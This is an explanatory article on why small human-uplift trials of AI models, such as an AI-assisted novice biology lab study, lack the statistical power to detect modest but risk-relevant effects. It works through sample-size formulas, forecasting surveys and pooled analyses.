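# Why Small Human-Uplift Studies of AI Models Cannot Detect the Modest Effects That Matter for Risk

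## What a human-uplift study measures and how statistical power works

A human-uplift study measures how access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task. Researchers compare a group that uses the model with a group that works without it, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Such studies have covered programming, medicine and legal work. Those that inform safety decisions mostly test whether a model would help someone do serious harm. The UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, describes their purpose as assessing how bad actors might use advanced AI for harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search.

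Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, define the term more broadly, as a measurement of how AI access affects human performance on any task relative to a control group. They also call the name a misnomer, because some of these studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word "uplift" because it presents improvement as the expected result, although AI access may leave performance unchanged or make it worse.

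Evaluators usually test a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that the model answers by itself. For some years benchmark scores could help rule out a danger, because a model that knew less about a subject than experts gave little cause for alarm. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that benchmark scores no longer suffice for this in biology, because models now outscore experts on most of the benchmarks. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. Such a score doesn't show what a novice could do with the model, because the novice has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and carry out the advice by hand. An uplift study measures all of this because it scores the person using the model.

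Developers also have reason to run these studies because they word some of their safety thresholds in terms of human ability. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A benchmark score does not directly measure either. Anthropic listed a biology uplift trial among the risk evaluations in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6. Such trials were uncommon not long before. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic, with groups of eight to ten people.

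Governments commission such studies too. The UK institute asked RAND, an American research organisation, to find out how much AI helps non-expert cyber attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting trial of 157 people.

### How a two-arm trial runs

Most uplift studies are randomised trials with at least two groups, called arms, including 15 of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners. Researchers randomly assign participants to the arms, and the control arm does not get the AI model. A trial that the research group Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 shows the steps.

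Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, so they accepted only adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. They advertised around Boston, paid by the hour, and enrolled 153 people, most of them undergraduates. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes that most of the specialists interviewed for it favoured some AI training or prior familiarity, but warns that training can introduce a confounder, a second difference between the arms that is mixed up with the effect of the model. Hong and colleagues gave both arms the same training before anyone knew who would get the models.

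An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. If participants had chosen for themselves, the more motivated ones might have picked the AI and done better for unrelated reasons. Random assignment balances such differences between the arms on average, including those nobody thought to measure. A study without a control arm lacks this protection. *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025) compared students' work before and after they used ChatGPT, and notes that the lack of a control group makes it difficult to attribute any change to the assistant.

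Measured uplift also depends on what the control arm may use. Active Site's control participants had search engines, videos and online textbooks, while firewalls blocked AI tools. The AI arm had the same internet access plus current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. A study with ordinary safeguards in place would measure something closer to the uplift from the public product. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that access to several models at once may improve performance because people can check one model's answer against another's. The result is then only weak evidence about any single model.

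Participants in both arms spent 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together represented a longer biological workflow. They received goals but no instructions. The choice of task determines what "success" means, and there is no agreed definition. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that the meaning of uplift should follow from an explicit threat model that states who might cause the harm and with what skill and resources.

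Participants almost certainly knew whether they had an AI, but the staff who graded their samples did not. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both arms before grading, so that no grader could favour either arm.

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues had also registered completion of all three core tasks as the single primary outcome, the result on which the main conclusion would rest. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6 per cent). The analysis counted dropouts as non-completers, because removing them could undo the balance created by random assignment. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

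### Measuring the size of an effect

In a hypothetical trial with 50 people in each arm, 10 people (20 per cent) succeed without AI and 15 (30 per cent) succeed with it.

The risk difference is the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it, here 10 percentage points. ("Risk" here means the success rate. The term comes from medicine, where the outcome was usually an illness.) The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, 30/20 = 1.5, and a value of 1 means no difference. The odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it, where odds are successes divided by failures. The odds are 15/35 with AI and 10/40 without it, so the odds ratio is about 1.71.

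Readers often mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio. The two are nearly equal when success is rare but differ more as it becomes common, with the odds ratio always further from 1. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports the UK institute's finding that AI makes it "almost five times more likely" that a non-expert can write a feasible protocol for a difficult laboratory procedure. Writers use that phrase for either ratio. If, hypothetically, 10 per cent of an internet-only group succeeded, a risk ratio of five would put the AI group at 50 per cent, while an odds ratio of five would put it at about 36 per cent.

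In many studies, graders score work on a scale instead of passing or failing it. Researchers commonly measure the effect with the standardised difference, *d*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Suppose graders in the invented trial also gave marks out of 100. If the averages were 56 with AI and 50 without, and the standard deviation was 20, then *d* would be 6/20 = 0.3.

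Researchers report the uncertainty in any of these measures with a confidence interval, a range of effect sizes computed so that, over repeated studies, it contains the true effect at a stated rate, usually 95 per cent. For the risk difference, the calculation starts with the variance from each arm, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the arm's success rate and *n* its number of participants. This is 0.30 × 0.70/50 = 0.0042 with AI and 0.20 × 0.80/50 = 0.0032 without. The square root of their sum, 0.0074, is the standard error, 0.086, which is the typical amount by which chance moves the measured difference from one study to the next. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 17 percentage points, to each side of the measured 10-point difference, so it runs from −7 to +27 points.

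The other measures tell the same story. (All figures in the table are calculations for the invented trial, from standard large-sample approximations; the intervals for the two ratios come from the same procedure on a logarithmic scale.)

| Measure | Result | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 10 points | −7 to 27 points |
| Risk ratio | 1.5 | 0.75 to 3.0 |
| Odds ratio | 1.71 | 0.68 to 4.3 |
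| Standardised difference (*d*) | 0.30 | −0.09 to 0.69 |

So the data fit an AI model that has no effect or slightly lowers the success rate about as well as they fit one that triples it. With ten times as many people and the same success rates (150 of 500 against 100 of 500), the effect size would still be 10 percentage points, but the interval would shrink to between about 5 and 15.

### Significance, errors and power

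To test for significance, the analyst assumes that the AI makes no difference and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data. This probability is the *p*-value. For the invented trial it is about 0.25, so if the AI made no difference, about one trial in four would still show a gap of 10 points or more in either direction. Before the study, researchers choose a significance level, α, usually 0.05, and they call a result significant if the *p*-value is below it.

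This procedure can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a significant result when the AI has no effect, and α is the probability of getting one in that case. A false negative is a non-significant result when there is an effect, and its probability is β. Statistical power is 1 − β, the probability that a study yields a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists.

A study's power depends on the size of the true effect. If AI truly raises success from 20 to 30 per cent, a trial with 50 people per arm has a power of about 21 per cent, so nearly four in five such trials would miss the effect. The trial's power reaches 80 per cent only if AI more than doubles the success rate, from 20 to about 45 per cent. That rise of 25 points is its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80 per cent. These figures also come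 from the approximation above.

For a given number of participants, reducing the risk of a false positive increases the risk of a false negative. With 30 people per arm and a true *d* of 0.4, the formula below gives a power of about 34 per cent at α = 0.05 and about 10 per cent at α = 0.005. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends the stricter level for novel claims and puts the power of this design at less than 20 per cent.

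### The two sample-size formulas

Researchers who plan a study turn the calculation round: they choose the effect they want to detect and solve for the number of participants. For two average scores the formula is

n = 2 × (z(α/2) + z(β))² / d²

Here *n* is the number of participants in each arm and *d* is the standardised difference the study should detect. The two *z* terms are distances, in standard errors, along the standard normal curve, the bell-shaped curve that describes how far chance moves results. A share α/2 of the area under the curve lies beyond z(α/2), which is 1.96 for α = 0.05. α is halved because the test allows for a difference in either direction. Similarly, a share β, the false-negative rate, lies beyond z(β), which is 0.84 for a power of 80 per cent (β = 0.20).

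The formula comes from the standard error of the difference between two averages, which is √(2/n) when scores have a standard deviation of 1. A measured difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. But measured differences scatter around the true one, so a true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would produce a significant result only half the time. To produce one 80 per cent of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger. So *d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), and solving for *n* gives the formula. The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the version for a single group, which is the same without the 2.

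With the usual settings, the numerator is 15.7, so detecting a *d* of 0.4 requires 99 people per arm and detecting 0.2 requires 393. Halving the effect quadruples the sample because *d* is squared in the formula. To detect an effect half as large, a study must halve its standard error, which shrinks only with the square root of *n*.

Rearranged, the formula gives the minimum detectable effect for a study of a given size as 2.8 × √(2/n), or 0.56 for 50 people per arm. *Bloom* (2025), a trial of language-model support for behaviour change, had 54 participants in two conditions and reports that it could detect a difference between them only if *d* was at least 0.78. The differences it measured between conditions were between −0.22 and 0.23.

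For two success rates the formula is

n = (z(α/2) + z(β))² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates in the two arms. Each product p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no result, and takes the place that the standard deviation had in the formula for scores. Detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent takes 291 people per arm, nearly six times the size of the invented trial. A rise from 20 to 25 per cent takes 1,091. That is slightly less than four times as many, because the variance term changes a little along with the rates.

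Hong and colleagues planned their trial this way. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8 per cent of the control arm and 40.4 per cent of the AI arm would complete the core tasks, and they aimed for 90 per cent power. They tested only for a benefit from AI, so α replaces α/2 and the two *z* terms become 1.64 and 1.28. The formula gives 73 people per arm. Their figure was about 75, which matches a common variant of the calculation that pools the two arms' variance. Such a plan depends on the two assumed rates, which nobody knows before the trial.

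The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks, but collecting more answers from a model is easier than recruiting more people for an uplift study. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example in which researchers cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 per cent by having the model answer each question more times.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, not that there is no effect. In the invented trial, the data are also compatible with a threefold gain. How much a null result rules out depends on the size of effect the study could have detected. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), an experiment with AI agents in prediction markets, computes a minimum detectable effect for each of its null results. Letting the agents communicate made no significant difference, and that result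 is informative because the design could have detected an effect of about 7 per cent of a standard deviation. Telling the agents to act strategically also made no significant difference, but the design could exclude only large effects of that instruction, so a small one remains possible.

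## Which effect sizes matter for risk, and how many participants they require

Whether a missed effect matters depends on what it could lead to. Risk analysts often compare dangers by expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose an AI model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill a million people. Expected deaths rise by 1,000 a year. If another model adds 10 percentage points, a hundred times as much, to the yearly chance of an accident that would kill 100 people, expected deaths rise by only 10 a year.

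Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applies this reasoning to individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. He multiplies the number of people in a population by the share who have the necessary skill, the share who would escape detection, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths that would follow. He then supposes that a randomised trial finds that AI enables a further 10 per cent of people with a science or engineering bachelor's degree to make a dangerous virus, and that AI also helps attackers to plan. Under these assumptions, the chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent a year. This increase of less than one percentage point adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in damage, which OpenAI's safety framework classes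 as severe harm.

These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the higher figure runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent, and its lower end equals his central estimate for the present. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

In a model of this kind, doubling the share of people with the skill doubles the risk from that group, even if the share was tiny. Righetti puts the present share among these graduates at about 1 per cent. By the formula for comparing two success rates, a trial would need roughly 85 people per arm to detect a rise from 1 to 11 per cent with 80 per cent power. To detect a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, it would need about 2,300 per arm.

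### Small gains over several steps

A complex project usually fails if any one of its steps fails. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives this as its reason for making success at all three core tasks the main outcome of its trial. If the steps are independent, so that success at one does not change the chance of success at another, the probability of completing the project is the product of the probabilities of success at each step.

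Suppose a novice has a 50 per cent chance of success at each of five independent steps, and AI raises each chance to 60 per cent. The chance of completing all five then rises from 3.1 to 7.8 per cent, about 2.5 times as high, because the 1.2-fold increase at each step compounds (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49).

A study of any single step with 50 people per arm would probably miss a rise from 50 to 60 per cent, because its power to detect one is about 17 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent power would take 385 people per arm. Testing the whole project would still take 371 per arm, because so few people complete all five steps, even though the gain is proportionally much larger.

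Results from the Active Site trial suggest that the independence assumption can fail badly. In the control arm, the success rates on the three core tasks were 55, 18 and 12 per cent. If success on each task were independent, 1.2 per cent of the arm would have completed all three, but 6.6 per cent did. Part of the gap comes from the design, because participants had to succeed at the easiest task before they could attempt the hardest. But multiplying the rates for only the two harder tasks still gives 2.2 per cent, a third of the actual rate. The same few people were probably good at all the tasks, although with only five completers chance may have played a part.

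When ability clusters in this way, gains compound less. In the extreme case, anyone who can do one of the five steps can do them all, so overall success rises from 50 per cent without AI to 60 per cent with it, a gain of only 1.2 times. Gains may also be uneven. If a model improves success at three of the five steps by 1.2 times and does nothing for the other two, the overall gain is 1.7 times if the steps are independent, rather than the 2.5 times it would be if all five improved. Success at a step also cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a step at which 90 per cent of people already succeed has little room for a gain.

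Gains against different barriers can also reinforce one another. Many experts Righetti interviewed described the barriers to an attack as a stack of imperfect layers. He notes that removing one layer may do little if the others are strong, but removing several can multiply the risk. A study that tests help with only one barrier cannot measure this combined effect.

### How forecasters translate trial results into risk

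A trial measures success at a task, so someone still has to judge how much risk a given success rate implies. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a Forecasting Research Institute paper, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for such judgements before the results of the Active Site trial were in.

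Most forecasters expected AI to help considerably. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. The actual rates were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 per cent, and virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40 per cent. The survey was small, and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups. They call the result "somewhat noisy" and draw no firm conclusion about whether skilled forecasters predict better than experts in the field.

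The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues then asked how different results from a 2026 repeat of the trial, using newer models, would change that estimate. If 5 per cent of novices succeeded without AI and 25 per cent with it, a fivefold gain, the median estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. If half the novices succeeded, it rose to 1.3 per cent.

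The forecasters therefore expected risk to rise with novices' success, but less than proportionally. They gave no estimate for a modest gain, but a straight line between the medians for 5 and 25 per cent success suggests that a rise from 5 to 7.5 per cent would add about 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk. That would add 50 expected deaths a year if the outbreak killed 100,000 people, or 1,000 if it killed two million. The true relationship may not be linear, so these figures show only the order of magnitude that the survey implies.

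Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, after learning the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate among the 65 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, it fell from 0.18 to 0.10 per cent.

Lowering the estimates was reasonable because the trial ruled out the 27 per cent success rate that the median forecaster had expected for novices with AI. Four of 77 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate between about 2 and 13 per cent. The trial provided much less information about the size of the gain, because its confidence interval for the risk ratio reached 2.62.

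Judgements like these can show which trial results would change informed people's minds, and by how much, which helps researchers choose the effect a study should be able to detect. They cannot establish the true risk, because too few attacks or outbreaks of this kind have occurred to test the forecasts. Righetti points out that experts have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents even when they used similar models. The forecasters' estimates were closer together in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the result, so their closer agreement is weak evidence of greater accuracy.

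The answers may also depend on which finding the question describes. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, an earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters, the median expert also started from a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent. That rose to 1.5 per cent under several hypothetical advances in AI. One was a model matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This benchmark result involves no human user, yet it moved the median further than a tenfold gain among novices did in the later survey. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different respondents and defined the event differently.

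### How many people each effect requires

The numbers in the table are calculated from the two sample-size formulas, assuming 80 per cent power and a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. They are not results from the works named, and they do not account for dropouts.

| True effect | Where the effect comes from | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.8 | Conventionally "large" | 25 |
| *d* = 0.5 | Conventionally "medium" | 63 |
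| *d* = 0.2 | Conventionally "small" | 393 |
| *d* = 0.1 | Half of "small" | 1,570 |
| 5 to 25 per cent | Fivefold gain in the forecasting survey | 47 |
| 12 to 27 per cent | Median forecast for the Active Site trial | 106 |
| 8 to 16 per cent | Superforecasters' median forecast | 256 |
| 30 to 40 per cent | Virologists' median forecast | 354 |
| 5 to 7.5 per cent | Hypothetical modest gain | 1,468 |
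| 6.6 to 9.4 per cent | 1.42-fold gain on the actual control rate | about 1,500 |

The ratio in the last row comes from Hong and colleagues, who pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.42 times as likely. Detecting a gain of that size in the main outcome would require a trial about twenty times as large as theirs. The superforecasters predicted the trial's results most accurately, but detecting the effect their forecast implied would still require more than three times as many participants as the trial had.

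A study large enough to detect a fivefold gain is therefore far too small to detect a modest one. METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a future finding with implications for policy. Detecting that gain from a control rate of 6.6 per cent requires 81 people per arm, close to the size of the Active Site trial. Detecting a gain of 2.8 points, as in the last row, requires more than eighteen times as many.

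Researchers can also calculate the minimum detectable effect from the number of people they have. With ten per arm, it is a *d* of about 1.25, or about 1.3 using an exact calculation that allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation. At a *d* of 1.25, the average person with AI would outscore nearly 90 per cent of the people without it, compared with about 58 per cent at a *d* of 0.2. If the outcome is pass or fail and 20 per cent pass without AI, a study of this size can reliably detect an increase only if the pass rate with AI reaches roughly 73 per cent.

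Some safety studies have been about this small, including the Anthropic trial with groups of eight to ten people. Larger studies are more common, but most still cannot detect small effects. The 16 studies that practitioners discussed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had a median of 110 participants. With 110 participants split into two equal arms, the minimum detectable *d* is 0.53.

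A small study can give a clear answer when the effect is very large. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave computer-based problems to ten people without a scientific background and 47 with one. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and even the lower end of that interval is a substantial gain. If the true ratio had been 1.2, a study with an interval this wide could hardly have distinguished it from no effect.

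### Which errors a safety study should avoid

The table uses the usual error rates, but researchers can choose others, and recent proposals for AI studies disagree about which kind of error matters more. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety researchers should worry more about missing a dangerous effect than about raising a false alarm. They want researchers to name the smallest effect of safety concern and plan for at least 95 per cent power to detect it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts more weight on false positives, arguing that they set bad precedents in a young field, and so uses a stricter significance level of 0.005.

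Each standard alone raises the required number of participants by about two-thirds. Meeting both would require about 2.5 times as many as the table gives, or about 3,800 per arm for the 1.42-fold gain.

The choice of the smallest effect of concern matters more. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold gain as their example. From a baseline of 5 per cent, detecting that gain requires only 77 people per arm, even at 95 per cent power. But in the forecasting survey, a fivefold gain more than doubled the forecast risk of an outbreak, so a study designed around that threshold could miss smaller gains that would still add to the risk. Developers' own commitments do not settle which threshold to use, because neither OpenAI's phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which Vaccaro and colleagues quote, nor Anthropic's thresholds specify an effect size.

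### Are small gains harmless?

One could object that modest gains in laboratory skill matter little because other obstacles dominate. An attacker must also obtain materials, set up a laboratory, and combine the separate tasks into one continuous project, none of which Hong and colleagues tested. If nearly everyone would fail at those other stages, a few more people who can pass the laboratory stage may make no practical difference.

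Suppose that only one person in 1,000 would get past all the other obstacles, and that AI raises success at the laboratory stage from 5 to 7.5 per cent. If the obstacles are independent, overall success rises from 5 to 7.5 in 100,000. The ratio is still 1.5, but the absolute increase is only 2.5 in 100,000. That increase matters only if a great many people might try or if a single success would be catastrophic. Righetti's model tries to estimate how many people might try and how much harm a success would cause.

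The objection is more convincing if the obstacles are not independent. People who get through the laboratory stage only because of AI may also be worse at obtaining materials or avoiding notice. The overall gain would then be less than 1.5-fold. This is consistent with the forecasters' view that a fivefold gain in the laboratory would only about double the risk.

A modest average effect can hide a large gain for a few people, and those few may account for most of the danger. Paskov and colleagues observe that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than average effects. Vaccaro and colleagues are likewise concerned with the worst-case gain for determined bad actors. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 5 to 55 per cent for one person in twenty and does nothing for the rest. The average rises only to 7.5 per cent, and a study would need 1,468 people per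 arm to detect that increase. An AI arm of 50 would contain two or three of the people who benefit.

There are reasons to expect such differences. Use of AI in the Active Site trial ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and 40 per cent of the AI arm never uploaded an image. METR stresses that the trial measured a combination of what the models could do and how well participants used them. An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might gain little at first but succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

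So far, though, the trial has produced no direct evidence of a hidden group with large gains. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used AI more did not do better, and prior experience with language models did not significantly change the effect of AI. The most skilled people also may not gain the most, because some of them would succeed without AI. In Righetti's scenario, the share with the necessary skill doubles from 20 to 40 per cent among people with laboratory doctorates, but rises elevenfold among those with bachelor's degrees.

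Testing for such differences takes still more people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends naming subgroups in advance and calculating the power to compare them. A study that splits its participants in half, say by skill with AI, needs four times as many people to detect a difference between the halves' gains as to detect an overall effect of the same size. Each half supplies only half the data, which doubles the variance of its measured gain, and subtracting one gain from the other doubles it again. Detecting a *d* of 0.5 within the most skilled tenth takes 63 such people per arm, or about 630 participants per arm unless the researchers specifically recruit skilled users.

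## When almost everyone fails or almost everyone succeeds

The number of people a pass-or-fail study needs depends on both how much AI helps and how many people succeed without it. If nearly everyone in both arms fails, the result depends on a handful of successes, and luck plays a large part in who succeeds. Researchers call this a floor effect. The opposite problem is a ceiling effect, where nearly everyone passes without AI, so even a very helpful model can raise the success rate only slightly.

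Suppose AI makes success 1.5 times as likely. If half the control arm succeeds, the rate rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and a study needs 55 people per arm to detect the gain. If only 5 per cent of the control arm succeeds, the rate rises by 2.5 points, and the study needs 1,468 people per arm. The required sample is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the gap between the arms. When success rates are low, halving them roughly halves the variance but cuts the squared gap to a quarter, so the required sample roughly doubles.

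The table gives the number of people per arm, calculated from that formula for 80 per cent power and a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

| Success rate without AI | To detect a risk ratio of 1.5 | To detect an odds ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 7,747 | 2,395 |
| 5 per cent | 1,468 | 513 |
| 10 per cent | 683 | 280 |
| 20 per cent | 291 | 169 |
| 50 per cent | 55 | 134 |
| 80 per cent | impossible | 258 |
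| 95 per cent | impossible | 959 |

A risk ratio of 1.5 is impossible in the last two rows, because even if everyone who used the model succeeded, the risk ratio would be at most 1.25. An odds ratio has no such limit, but the right-hand column shows that both extremes require more participants. Doubling the odds moves the success rate from 50 to 67 per cent, but only from 5 to 9.5 per cent or from 95 to 97.4 per cent.

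When success is rare, the precision of a risk ratio depends almost entirely on the number of successes, however many people take part. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

√(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of successes in arms of n₁ and n₂ people. With four successes in one arm and five in the other, the standard error is 0.65 if each arm has 77 people and 0.67 if each has 77,000. The larger trial measures the ratio no better, because it still has only nine successes. Detecting a ratio of 1.5 at low success rates takes nearly 200.

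### The success rates that Active Site planned for

In the Active Site trial, four of the 77 novices with AI succeeded, as did five of the 76 without it. Success required keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling DNA from smaller pieces, and producing a harmless virus.

The risk ratio of 0.79 suggests that AI was a slight disadvantage, but it would have been 1.23 if one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it. With two more and two fewer, it would have been 1.97. Active Site also notes in its own account of the trial that, with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

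Hong and colleagues had planned to use an ordinary test for two proportions, but that test relies on an approximation that is unreliable when successes are this rare. Before they learned who was in which arm, they replaced it with Fisher's exact test. Under that test, random assignment alone would put at least four of the nine successful people in the AI arm about 76 per cent of the time. For the test to give a significant result with five successes in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed 13, which is 17 per cent of its members and more than two and a half times the control rate.

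The planners had expected higher numbers. They had used pilot simulations to estimate a success rate for each task, then combined the rates, allowing for some correlation between cell culture and virus production.

| Task | Planned, without AI | Planned, with AI | Actual, without AI | Actual, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
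| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planners' estimate of the success rate for cell culture without AI was nearly right, but in the other two tasks the control group succeeded less than a third as often as they had assumed. They had also expected most of the benefit from AI in those two tasks and hardly any in cell culture, where the largest gain appeared.

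The planned rates would have given the trial 90 per cent power. Using the observed control rate of 6.6 per cent, Hong and colleagues calculated a power of about 36 per cent for an odds ratio of 2 and 73 per cent for an odds ratio of 3. Those odds ratios correspond to success rates of 12.3 and 17.4 per cent, or risk ratios of about 1.9 and 2.7. So the trial had less than the usual 80 per cent power even to detect a success rate about 2.7 times as high as the control group's. If AI had multiplied success by 2.15, as the plan assumed, the formula gives a power of about 46 per cent.

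Hong and colleagues did relax some of the criteria. On the second day, after few participants passed a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid, they introduced a looser standard for moving on to the next tasks. After the trial ended, but before unblinding, they cut the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level because participants had received so little starting material. Only 23 of the 153 participants met even the lower threshold.

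They suggest that future researchers run larger pilots to estimate the control rate, or give participants more time. A small pilot gives an imprecise estimate when success is rare. If four of 20 pilot participants succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 8 to 42 per cent. If none of the 20 succeeds, the true rate could be as high as about 14 per cent.

### Cell culture and partial progress

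Cell culture gave the most precise result of the three core tasks, because its success rate was near the middle of the range from 0 to 100 per cent. In the full analysis, which counts dropouts as failures, 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without it. The risk ratio was 1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.62, and the one-sided *p*-value was 0.059, just short of significance.

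Hong and colleagues also ran a per-protocol analysis, restricted to the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finished every task early. Among them, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI (79.7 per cent) and 40 of 64 without it (62.5 per cent). The risk ratio barely changed, at 1.28, but the interval narrowed to between 1.02 and 1.63, and the *p*-value fell to 0.025. This result is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because AI may have affected who stayed.

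People with AI were also quicker at cell culture. Over the study period, they spent about six fewer days without a success, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts, compared with four for those without AI. Neither arm was significantly faster at DNA assembly, virus production or the full set of core tasks.

A pass-or-fail outcome gives no credit to someone who nearly finishes. Hong and colleagues had registered an easier milestone for each task. The AI arm did better on every milestone except the one for virus production, where the arms were almost equal, but none of the differences was significant. They then divided the tasks, excluding the warm-up, into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI arm was ahead at 21. Active Site's own summary counts 17 steps, with the AI arm ahead at 16.

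The 22 comparisons are far from independent, though. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task also counts at the four before it, so if AI only helped people get started, the AI arm could lead at every later step too. The AI arm's lead had one important exception, the final step of DNA assembly. More people with AI started that task and got well into it, but slightly fewer finished.

To get a single measure of progress on each task, Hong and colleagues used an ordinal regression, a model for outcomes that fall in a natural order. It gave a probability of between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task, that AI helped people advance further. The model assumes that AI changes the odds of getting beyond each step by the same factor. The DNA assembly results do not fit that assumption well, because the early lead disappeared at the end. The step counts are reasonable evidence that AI helped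 novices get started, but weaker evidence that it would help them finish.

### What the pooled estimate assumes

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks (the warm-up, the three core tasks and a final measurement exercise). Only nine people completed the core sequence, but the reported rates imply 279 successes on individual tasks, so a combined analysis has many more successes to compare.

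The study used a hierarchical model, which gives each participant a skill level and each task a difficulty. The model allows the effect of AI to differ between tasks but treats the five effects as draws from a common distribution, so the estimate for each task depends partly on the results for the others. If AI seems to help with most tasks, the model attributes part of a poor result on a task with few successes to chance.

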